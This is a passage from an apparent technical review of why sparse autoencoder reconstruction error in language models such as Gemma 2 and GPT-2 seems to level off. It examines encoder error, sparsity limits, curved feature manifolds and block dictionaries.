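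Engels and colleagues were not surprised by the failure, because random directions are a poor imitation of a language model's features. They cite *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), in which a model responded realistically to synthetic activations only when they matched both the sparsity and the cosine similarities of real SAE latents. This is a fair reason to give the first test more weight, but it also means that the method works only if missing features have similar geometry to learned ones, which nobody can check directly.

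### Signs that the two parts differ

If the linear error consists largely of absent features, a dictionary that covers more of the relevant features should leave less linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone, so that all their latents could represent one subject. These SAEs had smaller errors than the Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

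Engels and colleagues also looked for unlearned features in the linear and nonlinear error by trying to predict the squared length of each. If a vector is a sum of orthogonal features, each either off or on at a fixed strength, its squared length is easy to predict because each active feature of strength s adds s² to it. A probe whose vector is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, gives exactly this total. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the activations was almost perfectly predictable. The squared length of the nonlinear error was much less predictable than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

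They then trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. They chose an original SAE whose two parts were about equal in size, and trained each new SAE to convergence on about 100 million tokens. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE can still find a good deal of sparse structure in the nonlinear error, so this error is unlikely to consist only of arbitrary mistakes.

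### How much of the error comes from the encoder

An SAE can introduce error through its decoder, which may have learned slightly wrong directions, or through its encoder, which may give the latents the wrong values. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the term amortisation gap for the extra error that comes from using a trained encoder instead of solving for the best sparse code for each input. The gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code for every input.

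An SAE's encoder usually cannot do this, because it computes each latent's value with a single inner product. Suppose two feature directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, and the activation is 3 times the first plus 2 times the second. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, it returns 3.4 and 2.6, because each feature adds a fifth of its strength to the other's latent. Solving for both values together would give 3 and 2.

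Training can adjust the encoder to cancel some of this interference, but not all of it. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that it cannot recover every sparse code, even when a better algorithm could. In outline, for n features in d dimensions, with n larger than d:

1. Show the encoder one feature at a time. Each latent must return the correct strength for its own feature.
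2. Show it two features together. The encoder is linear before σ, so each latent now receives its own feature's strength plus interference from the other feature.
3. For both values to stay correct, the interference must be zero. This holds for every pair, so each latent must ignore all features but its own.
4. The table of responses of n latents to n features would then have nonzero entries only on its diagonal, and so have rank n. But the information passes through only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, which is a contradiction.

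O'Neill and colleagues proved this for ReLU and did not test TopK or JumpReLU, but the argument also applies to those functions because they too leave the values of active latents unchanged. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case result. The encoder must fail on some inputs but may still come close on most.

The interference depends on how many latents are active at once, so widening the dictionary need not reduce it. If k features of similar strength point in unrelated directions in d dimensions, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the squared error from interference is about (k − 1)/d of the activation's squared length. With 60 active latents in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, this is 1.6% at any width. Related features overlap more. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the amortisation gap as largest when features are correlated or form hierarchies,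 as is common in real networks.

Better encoders have brought modest gains in reconstruction. On small synthetic problems, O'Neill and colleagues compared SAEs with sparse coding, which optimises the code separately for each input. Sparse coding matched the true codes more than 10% better, but its reconstruction error at the same sparsity was only slightly lower. They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. An ordinary ReLU encoder reached a normalised error of 0.061 with about 36 active latents, and an encoder with an extra hidden layer reached 0.055 with about 31. Sparse coding did worse, at 0.070, but its effective L0 was only about 19 and they had not optimised their implementation.

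Engels and colleagues measured the encoder's share of the error at several widths, which matters for the floor. They kept the decoders of the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy method that also readjusts the values of the latents it has chosen. It used the same number of latents per token as the original encoder. The total FVU fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear FVU stayed almost the same. They suggest that the algorithm mainly removed easy linear errors, such as shrinkage.

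So at this layer the encoder probably does not cause most of the flat nonlinear error. The test is not conclusive, because a greedy method may itself miss the best code, and the choice of algorithm can make a large difference. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried four methods on fixed dictionaries of 4,096 latents for 512-dimensional activations. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which solves for the best values of all the chosen latents after each new choice, reduced the relative reconstruction error by 15 to 25% compared with the trained encoder. Two other standard methods achieved only part of that reduction. These dictionaries were small and had an unusual, restricted decoder, so the same improvement may not be possible in Gemma Scope.

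Changing the encoder after training also leaves in place a dictionary that has adapted to the original encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trained SAEs with matching pursuit as the encoder from the start. Their dictionary directions overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs, but the latents they activated together overlapped less. Training with an encoder that can handle overlap thus produces a different dictionary, and a test with frozen decoders cannot measure the benefit of that change.

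### Errors that come from the limit on active latents

If a better encoder hardly reduces the nonlinear error, the cause may be the sparsity limit. A token may contain more learned features than the SAE can activate, so the reconstruction leaves some out even though the dictionary has latents for them. In the scheme of Engels and colleagues, this counts as introduced error, because the SAE sets a learned feature to zero. A linear map would predict this error badly, because which features the SAE omits depends on the other features active on the token.

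This explanation fits several of their results. The error would remain with a different encoder, since gradient pursuit had to use the same number of latents. It would also change little with width, unless each new latent could represent several features at once. And it would fall when the SAE can activate more latents, as the nonlinear FVU does when L0 rises. Interference between unrelated latents would instead grow with L0. Engels and colleagues did not test this explanation, and errors in the decoder's directions could also contribute. But if the explanation is right, much of the floor at fixed k results from the choice of k, and more latents per token might be able to describe everything in the activations.

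### Does the network use what the SAE leaves out?

SAE reconstructions made GPT-4's predictions worse, which suggests that the error is more than noise the network ignores, but doesn't show which part of the error matters. Predicting the error from activations can't show this either because, as Shi and colleagues point out, later layers don't necessarily use everything that can be read from an activation. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and observe how the network's predictions change.

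Engels and colleagues inserted SAE reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which increased the model's text-prediction loss. They then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error and measured how much of the increase disappeared. Each part removed a share of the increase roughly proportional to its size, whether they measured size by length or by variance explained. The linear part may have removed slightly more than its proportional share.

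Neither part therefore seems to be mostly noise with little effect on the model's output, although either could contain some such noise if the rest of it matters more than its size suggests. Adding back the nonlinear error could improve the loss simply by correcting the SAE's mistakes, so the result does not show that the nonlinear part contains information missing from the reconstruction. For example, if the SAE wrongly activates a latent for French, adding back the nonlinear error removes the false signal.

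The SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on the error also suggest that it is not pure noise. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in all 3,584 dimensions, the bound of Fletcher and colleagues implies that any dictionary of 16,384 latents with 60 active would leave at least 73% of the variance unexplained, or at least 68% with 131,072 latents. The new SAEs left 59% of the nonlinear error's variance unexplained, which is too low for such noise if their sizes and sparsities were in this range. The comparison does not exclude noise concentrated in fewer dimensions.

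In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) had earlier found that SAE errors disrupt a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. When he replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, the next-token probabilities changed about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as when he used random points at the same distance from the original activations. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, which remained when he replaced the activation at only one token. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that lowering the reconstruction error may not make them more faithful to the model.

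Later work changed the baseline, because a random direction spreads over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, including many in which activations hardly vary and to which the model may be insensitive. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report: activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, found that moving an activation towards another real activation affected the output more than moving it in a random direction. They later lost some confidence in this result, because their direction involved subtracting the original activation, and that subtraction could itself affect the output.

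Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed that problem with a baseline that does not use the original activation. Compared with this baseline, the errors of ordinary SAEs no longer looked unusually harmful, and their effects stayed close to the baseline's at different distances. By contrast, the errors of end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output, had little effect at short distances, but their effect rose sharply beyond a distance of about 50.

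Against the better baseline, ordinary SAE errors no longer appear especially harmful. They still affect the model about as much as typical variation between activations does, and more than isotropic noise of the same size would. This agrees with the proportional recovery that Engels and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different models.

The damage may also pass through only a few later features. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes verbs agree with their subjects across a relative clause. Removing the SAE errors from the circuit destroyed its performance, but restoring a narrow group of SAE features in later layers repaired it completely. One hypothesis in the post is that the errors contain intermediate steps of features that the model computes over several layers. A reader asked in a comment whether the linear or the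 nonlinear part of the error was responsible. If only the nonlinear part matters, the errors may be cancelling the SAE's own mistakes, and hidden features would not be needed to explain the damage.

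## Do curved and multi-dimensional features set a floor?

Curved features can make an SAE's error fall very slowly as the dictionary widens, but nobody has shown that they leave any error at infinite width. Zaher and colleagues argue that they do, but the argument fails even for a circle. They also found that the fitted floors in Gemma 2 are higher at layers where the activations have higher intrinsic dimension and curvature, and this pattern may be real. Michaud and colleagues suggest that common curved features could also take up latents that could have represented rare features. In their model, this slows the fall in error but does not stop it.

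### Tiling a circle

A latent adds a multiple of one fixed direction, so it suits a feature that is either absent or present with some strength. Other features need more than one direction. For example, language models represent some cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. It can be a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional shape, and each of its points corresponds to one value of the feature. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number gives the position along it, but it spans a two-dimensional plane.

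Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin, and the SAE can activate only one latent per input. The best dictionary spaces its n directions evenly, and each latent reconstructs the arc nearest to it. The FVU is then about 3.3/n². Six latents bring it below 10%, 19 bring it below 1%, and 58 bring it below 0.1%, so each tenfold reduction takes about 3.2 times as many latents.

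Covering a manifold with small patches in this way is called tiling, and it needs many more latents as the intrinsic dimension d grows. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents cuts the squared error to about a quarter but takes 2^d times as many latents. The squared error therefore falls as n^(−2/d), where n is the number of latents.

If the SAE can activate two latents at once, four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, so adding more brings no improvement. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the related point that no single latent covers the whole of a curved manifold such as a sphere or Möbius strip, but a group of latents can reconstruct it.

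Tiling a manifold takes more dictionary latents than using a basis, but fewer of them are active at once. A basis can need as many active latents as the number of dimensions the manifold spans. When k is small and a token contains many features, tiling one manifold leaves more active latents for the other features. A manifold may therefore slow the fall in error only because the SAE has too few active latents to use a basis.

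### Floors and geometry in Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues estimated the geometry of each layer of Gemma 2 from up to 50,000 activations, and measured the SAEs' errors on different text. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. To measure curvature, they fitted a flat patch of about that dimension to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and calculated the share of the variance that the patch missed. Their curvature score is how much this share increased when they repeated the calculation with 200 neighbours. The share rises on a curved manifold because the wider neighbourhood bends further from the patch.

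Floors could be fitted at six layers, three in each of two models. Within each model, ranking the layers by their floor at k = 50 gives the same order as ranking them by intrinsic dimension or by curvature. A random ordering would match one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both. Because intrinsic dimension and curvature give the same order, the six floors cannot show which of them matters. The order is also the same at k = 32, 64 and 75, but those floors come from the same fitted surfaces, so they add little independent evidence.

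The exponents fitted without a floor cover all 68 layers, which gives a larger sample. Layers with higher curvature have smaller exponents, so their error falls more slowly with width. Curvature alone explains 98% of the variation in these exponents between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. A formula fitted to the 2B model also predicts the 9B model's exponents with an R-squared of 0.92, almost as high as the 0.93 from fitting the 9B model directly.

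But neighbouring layers have similar exponents, so anything that changes smoothly with depth may appear to predict them. A flexible curve based only on depth explains 99% of the variation in both models. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out blocks of consecutive layers, dropped the layers next to each block, and predicted the held-out exponents from the rest. On this test, the depth curve did worse than predicting the average, while intrinsic dimension and curvature together reached an R-squared of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model.

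Geometry therefore predicts exponents better than depth does, although flexible curves often predict poorly outside the range they were fitted to. Neither geometry nor depth could predict what remained after the other's fit was subtracted. Some other property that varies smoothly between layers could still be responsible for both the geometry and the exponents.

The curvature score can also be positive for flat data. Suppose the estimated intrinsic dimension is 20, but noise makes an activation's neighbours differ from it in hundreds of unrelated directions. A 20-dimensional patch would miss about 0.33 of the variance among 30 such neighbours and 0.90 among 200. The difference gives a curvature score of 0.57, even though the data are flat. Real activations are probably less extreme, but a high score could still partly reflect the unstructured components that Gao and colleagues proposed, even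 though Zaher and colleagues present curvature as a separate cause of the floor.

### Manifolds with known curvature

Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together across Gemma's layers, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 synthetic manifolds to vary the two separately. Each manifold started as a flat patch of 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. They bent it by adding 256 cosine waves in random directions, and the waves' amplitude controlled the curvature. Thirteen manifolds had an amplitude of zero and stayed flat.

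They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on each manifold, at five widths from 256 to 4,096 latents. Every width had the same stopping rule and 20,000-step limit, and each step used new points. Unlike in Gemma Scope, the amount of training was not designed to vary with width, but the step limit could still have stopped some wide SAEs early.

For the 113 curved manifolds with at least 7 dimensions, the table shows the R-squared for predicting two measurements from a manifold's geometry. The first is the slope of the error against width on logarithmic axes, and the second is the error at 4,096 latents.

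| Quantity predicted | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension mainly predicts how fast the error falls, and curvature mainly predicts how much error remains at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, with a normalised error below 0.00002. The least curved of the other manifolds had errors between 0.0006 and 0.004.

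The SAE can reconstruct the flat manifolds easily because it can use a basis. A flat patch with 16 dimensions needs only 32 latents, of which at most 16 are active at once. The cosine waves spread the curved manifolds over all 128 dimensions, so a basis could need far more active latents than k allows. For a 10-dimensional patch, the waves contribute about 1% of the total variance at the lowest amplitude and nearly 80% at the highest. Greater curvature in this experiment therefore means both a sharper bend and more variance outside the original flat patch.

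Zaher and colleagues use the error at 4,096 latents as a proxy for the floor, but the error can be high without a floor. If curvature doubled the coefficient A in a pure power law, the error would double at every width while the floor, B, stayed at zero. If curvature raised B instead, it would also flatten the curve, so curvature should predict the slope. But curvature alone explains only 9% of the variation in slope. This suggests that curvature mostly raised A, although floors too small to affect the slope at these widths would also fit the result.

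The weak relationship is also a problem for their explanation of Gemma, where curvature is the best single predictor of the slope. They attribute this to floors that flatten the curves. The synthetic slopes come from the same kind of fit, without a floor term, so large enough floors should have produced the same effect there.

### The argument for a permanent residual

Zaher and colleagues also give a geometric reason why curvature might leave an error at infinite width:

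1. Close to any activation, a manifold with d intrinsic dimensions looks like a flat d-dimensional tangent space.
2. At a distance r from that activation, the manifold departs from the tangent space by an amount proportional to the curvature times r². These departures can point in up to d(d + 1)/2 further directions.
3. Any k latents span a flat subspace with at most k dimensions. If k is less than d + d(d + 1)/2, this subspace may be too small to contain both the tangent space and all the directions of bending.
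4. Part of the departure then lies outside the subspace, so they conclude that an error remains even with infinitely many latents.

The six Gemma layers have estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26. The threshold in step 3 is 135 for 15 dimensions and 377 for 26, so k = 50 is well below it. The regressions on synthetic manifolds start at 7 dimensions because an SAE with k = 32 has enough active latents to span every direction of bending in manifolds of 6 or fewer dimensions.

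The conclusion does not follow, because r is not fixed. It would hold if the same k latents had to reconstruct every point in a neighbourhood of a given size. But an SAE selects latents separately for each input, so their span only has to pass close to that input. As the dictionary becomes denser, the nearest latents move closer to the input, r goes to zero, and so does the second-order departure.

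The circle is a counterexample to the condition for a permanent residual. It is curved, with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a threshold of 2, so an SAE with k = 1 meets the condition. But the SAE's error is about 3.3/n², which approaches zero as n grows. The covering argument for TopK SAEs gives the same limit of zero for manifolds of any shape.

Curvature can still slow the fall in error. If the SAE uses only the latent nearest to the input, the distance r to that latent shrinks as n^(−1/d), and the squared error as n^(−2/d). If it combines several nearby latents that approximately span the tangent space, the only remaining error is the manifold's second-order departure from that space. This departure shrinks as r², so the squared error shrinks as r⁴, or n^(−4/d). *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) proves reconstruction bounds for the corresponding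 statistical methods, which approximate a manifold with points or flat pieces.

The table applies these rates to the lowest and highest intrinsic dimensions at the six Gemma layers.

| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent with the nearest latent | Increase in width that halves the error | Exponent with flat pieces | Increase in width that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 | 180 times | 0.27 | 13 times |
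| 26 | 0.08 | 8,200 times | 0.15 | 91 times |

These rates apply only once the latents are dense on the manifold, which may never happen at trainable widths. A grid of one million latents has about 2.5 positions along each direction in 15 dimensions and 1.7 in 26. The distance r therefore stays large, and the second-order departure can stay large too. So a curved manifold can produce a floor in practice, even though the error goes to zero at infinite width.

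Zaher and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit. They describe the error at the largest synthetic width as "distinct from an identified infinite-width floor", and they do not claim that real training runs reach the asymptotic part of the curve. In an earlier abstract, on the International Conference on Machine Learning page, they make the stronger claim that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold "must leave behind" an irreducible residual, and they do not mention the synthetic experiment. In a later version, they add that experiment and call the order of the six floors suggestive evidence, but they still claim that the curvature residual does not vanish at infinite width.

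### When common manifolds absorb the latents

A manifold can also affect the rest of the dictionary, because latents that tile it cannot represent anything else. Michaud and colleagues study this competition with a capacity-allocation model, which they adapt from Ari Brill's 2024 work on neural scaling laws. The model assumes that features occupy orthogonal subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. The total loss is then

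L(n) = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature when it is present. The nᵢ add up to the width n. Training is assumed to find the allocation with the lowest total loss.

If features are manifolds instead of simple directions, an extra latent can either represent a new feature or cover an already represented one more finely. Michaud and colleagues keep the assumption that the frequency pᵢ of feature i falls as i^(−(1+α)), and add that the loss on each feature falls as nᵢ^(−β), where nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it. At the best allocation, adding a latent to any feature reduces the total loss by the same amount, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

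What happens as n grows depends on which exponent is larger:

| Condition | Total loss falls as | Number of features found grows as |
|---|---|---|
| β greater than α | n^(−α) | n |
| β less than α | n^(−β) | n^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

When β is less than α, common manifolds take up a large share of the latents however wide the dictionary is. For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, these formulas imply that a dictionary of one million latents would represent only about 7,500 features and use roughly 35% of its latents for the most common one. Doubling the width would let it represent about 62% more features.

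A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed only one latent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

Neither row of the table contains a constant, so the model predicts a slower power law instead of a floor. With β = 0.05, the loss falls by only 19% when the width grows 64-fold, and halving it takes about a million times as many latents. Fitting such a curve over the widths that researchers can train could easily give a positive asymptote. Many rare features would also remain undiscovered, because a new latent would often reduce the loss more by refining a common manifold than by representing a rare feature.

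A true constant would appear if the loss on some manifold levelled off above zero. But the loss in this model includes a sparsity penalty that also creates a floor, so a plateau in the total loss need not mean there is unexplained variance.

### Are real SAEs tiling manifolds?

Michaud and colleagues say they do not know whether real SAEs are in the regime where β is less than α. To estimate β, they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial manifolds. On a circle, the latents spread out and activated on shorter arcs as their number grew, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. On hollow spheres with more dimensions, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. For spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a β of about 0.05.

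The result changed when the points also varied in length, as they would if a feature's strength varied. With lengths between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had probably learned a basis, with one latent for the positive and one for the negative direction of each dimension. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues consider variation in length more realistic and say this is probably the strongest argument against manifolds causing the problem in practice.

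These experiments used a sparsity penalty, so they may not predict the behaviour of TopK SAEs. With a fixed k, activating fewer latents on one manifold does not directly lower the loss, but it leaves more latents for other features. Experiments on one manifold at a time cannot measure this benefit. The artificial manifolds also spanned few dimensions, so a basis for them needs few latents. Michaud and colleagues are unsure what would happen if a manifold with few intrinsic dimensions rippled through many more dimensions. The synthetic manifolds of Zaher and colleagues have this shape, and a basis for them could need more active latents than k allows.

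The other exponent, α, is just as uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate and found that frequency falls as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They suggest this implies an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would give an α of −0.26 or −0.43, but the model requires α to be positive. They also offer a more speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on the scaling exponents of language models. A β of 0.05 would be below that range, while the early plateau for manifolds with varying length would put β far above it.

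A more direct test is to look for latents with similar directions, since many latents covering a small manifold should be close together. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with a nearly parallel neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the 262,000-latent SAE that they examined more closely, each of these latents had a dead neighbour, so the pairs were not dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents in these pairs activated on single digits or letters. SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, had more latents with close neighbours, but some of these could be duplicates.

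This test would detect a finely tiled circle, since 26 evenly spaced latents are enough to give neighbours a cosine above 0.97. It is less sensitive to manifolds with more dimensions. If 10,000 latents pointed in random directions in a 7-dimensional subspace, a typical latent's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of only about 0.96. The scarcity of nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope is therefore evidence against heavy tiling of simple curves, but thousands of latents could still be tiling a manifold with more dimensions.

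## Does the floor move when the dictionary is built differently?

Zaher and colleagues describe the fitted floor as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given sparsity. If a new dictionary got below the floor with the same number of active latents, that would show the floor was a property of the earlier method, not of the activations. Several new designs lower the error or recover features better, but the published comparisons do not show that any of them lowers the floor.

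A lower loss at one width is not enough to show that the floor has moved. Under the joint law for GPT-4 at k = 32, the loss at 131,072 latents is 0.42. Suppose a new kind of dictionary lowers it by 10%. If the gain is 10% at every width, the floor also falls, from 0.20 to 0.18. But if the new dictionary only uses its latents more efficiently, performing like an old one with 3.7 times as many, the floor stays at 0.20. At 16 million latents, these two possibilities give losses of 0.27 and 0.28, so even a 128-fold increase in width barely separates them. Getting below the old floor would require cutting the loss by more than half at 131,072 latents, or by a third at 16 million.

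### Activation functions

Gao and colleagues compared activation functions at 32,768 latents. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and about as well as gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is. They then held L0 at 128 and varied the width, interpolating the errors for ReLU because a ReLU SAE cannot be set to an exact L0. The error fell faster with TopK than with ReLU, so the gap grew with scale.

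This comparison shows that the slopes differ, but not whether the exponent, the floor or both changed. A higher floor flattens a curve just as a smaller exponent does. For example, the joint law for GPT-4 has a slope of 0.108 at k = 128 and 100,000 latents. Either lowering the exponent from 0.22 to 0.18 or raising the floor from 0.18 to 0.25 would reduce the slope to 0.09.

ReLU SAEs may have a higher floor because their L1 penalty shrinks the active latents at any width. To measure this shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and solved for the activation values that gave the lowest error. The new values were larger on average for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two, so ReLU SAEs also learn worse directions or activate the wrong latents. Those faults could affect the exponent, the floor or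 both.

Switching to TopK did not remove the constant, since the joint law's floors come from TopK SAEs. Later activation functions may lower the error further. Yin and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the fixed function with a trainable ratio of polynomials, which adds 20 parameters to each SAE. They fine-tune a trained ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK SAE, keeping L0 at its original value. Reconstruction improved at every sparsity on all three language models they tested, but the extra training alone could have lowered the error if the original SAEs had not converged. The results across sparsities also do not show how the error changes with width.

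### Extra dense capacity

Another way to change the dictionary is to add a dense side channel, a few directions that contribute to the reconstruction on every token. One objection is that the extra capacity lowers the error trivially. In the extreme case, a side channel with a full linear map could copy the activation exactly and leave the latents unused.

Adding a smaller side channel of 32 dense directions to an SAE with k = 32 produces 64 active coefficients per token, so the result should still be compared with an ordinary SAE with k = 64. Under the joint law at 100,000 latents, doubling k from 32 to 64 lowers the loss from 0.43 to 0.385. The side channel is therefore an improvement over the ordinary design only if it brings the loss below 0.385.

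Ordinary SAEs can also learn dense directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents in Gemma Scope SAEs that activate on more than 10% of tokens. Moving an always-active latent into a side channel frees one of the k places, but the total number of active coefficients stays the same.

The flat nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found at two middle layers might suggest that even an unlimited dense channel cannot remove the floor, because it remains after a full linear map has been added to the SAE's output. But the result depends on keeping the SAE fixed. The nonlinear error can be rearranged as

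x − x̂ − Mx − c = [(I − M)x − c] − x̂

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket on the right is itself a linear map of x plus an offset, and M can be any matrix. The nonlinear error is therefore the part of the SAE's own reconstruction that no linear map of the activation can predict. If the SAE and the map were trained together, they could reduce this error to zero by switching the latents off. The flat nonlinear error does not set a lower limit for dictionaries with a dense channel.

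Engels and colleagues also tried adding linearly transformed outputs of SAEs from earlier in the model. This reduced the nonlinear error more than running gradient pursuit on the frozen dictionary did, and it also lowered the total error. The nonlinear error at a given width is therefore not fixed. But the earlier SAEs add active latents, so the code sizes being compared are not equal.

### Latents grouped into blocks

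A block dictionary divides its directions into small groups, called blocks, and switches each block on or off as a whole. A block of three directions can represent any point in a three-dimensional subspace, so one block can represent a circle that an ordinary SAE might cover with many latents.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to use blocks. Suppose a feature varies in every direction of a d-dimensional subspace, and an SAE can use only k < d latents at a time to reconstruct it. The paper proves that the number of latents n needed to reconstruct every value of the feature to within a distance ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). Equivalently, the largest squared error falls no faster than n^(−2k/(d−k)). This is the rate from the covering argument, with the dimension of one feature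 in place of the dimension of the whole activation space. The bound is a slow power law without a floor. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions is enough.

They tested this on synthetic activations in 768 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four features out of 256, plus a little noise. Each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions. Both dictionaries had 4,096 directions and 32 active coefficients, which the block version grouped into four blocks of eight. The table converts their results into the percentage of variance left unexplained within each feature's subspace.

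| Dimensions of the feature | TopK | Blocks of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 12 | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 52.9% | 17.0% |

The TopK SAE reconstructed the 16-dimensional features very poorly and spread each over about 650 latents. With 64 active coefficients, it used about 32 latents per feature and left only 7.4% of the variance unexplained. Averaged over the five rows, the blocks left 9.5% unexplained and TopK left 12.8%.

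This advantage must come mostly from training or from the encoder. A reconstruction from four blocks of eight is a sum of 32 directions, and an ordinary dictionary containing the same directions could produce the same sum. It may need each direction twice, once for each sign, because TopK latents are almost always positive while coordinates within a block can be negative. With the same number of active coefficients, grouping therefore cannot lower the best possible error by more than doubling the width would. When blocks do much better than that, the ordinary SAE falls short of what its size allows.

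Blocks did worse on GPT-2 small. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how well the model predicted text from the reconstructions, on a scale where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros and 100% means leaving them unchanged. The dictionaries in the table have 12,288 directions.

| Active coefficients | TopK | Blocks of two | Blocks of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.7% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| 60 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
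| 120 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| 240 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Larger blocks scored lower at every sparsity. The block SAEs in the main GPT-2 comparison also had a penalty that discouraged blocks from using all their dimensions, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that most features at this layer do not fill six-dimensional subspaces, so a block uses coefficients on directions that are unnecessary for representing the token.

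The choice of baseline can reverse the result. On Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared their blocks with a published ReLU SAE that had twice as many directions and 285 active latents. The blocks used 80 active coefficients and left 1.4% of the variance unexplained, while the ReLU SAE left 3.3%. But the two also differed in activation functions and training, so the gain may not come from the blocks.

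### Equal description length

Comparing dictionaries by their number of active coefficients may understate the advantage of blocks, because a code must also record which latents are active. Recording which 120 of 12,288 latents are active takes about 970 bits, while recording which 20 of 2,048 blocks are active takes about 160. A block dictionary could use the saved bits to activate more blocks.

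For GPT-2, this doesn't change the outcome. Suppose each value takes 8 bits, plus a sign bit for coordinates within a block. A TopK code with 120 active latents then takes about 1,930 bits, and a code with 40 active blocks of six takes about 2,440. The longer block code still scores slightly lower, at 99.3% compared with 99.5%.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found the opposite on DINOv3, an image model. They compared featurizers by description length because reconstruction alone favours large blocks. All three of their block designs described the activations more compactly than dictionaries of single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. Blocks may suit image models better than language models. The smaller blocks in this study may also waste fewer coefficients than the blocks of six used on GPT-2.

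A shorter description, though useful, does not establish a lower floor at fixed k. The floor formula counts active latents, and a block with three coordinates could count as one or three. Counting it as one gives blocks extra capacity without increasing k. Counting it as three makes the comparison fair in the number of coefficients but ignores the bits saved in identifying them. The fitted value of B(k) therefore depends partly on how researchers measure code size.

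Blocks can also train badly. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested them on 128 synthetic features, half lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. On average, the best-matching block explained 77% of the variance in a feature's contribution, compared with 36% for single latents in an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 65%. These scores measure how well one unit isolates one feature, so the SAE's total reconstruction error could be much smaller than they suggest.

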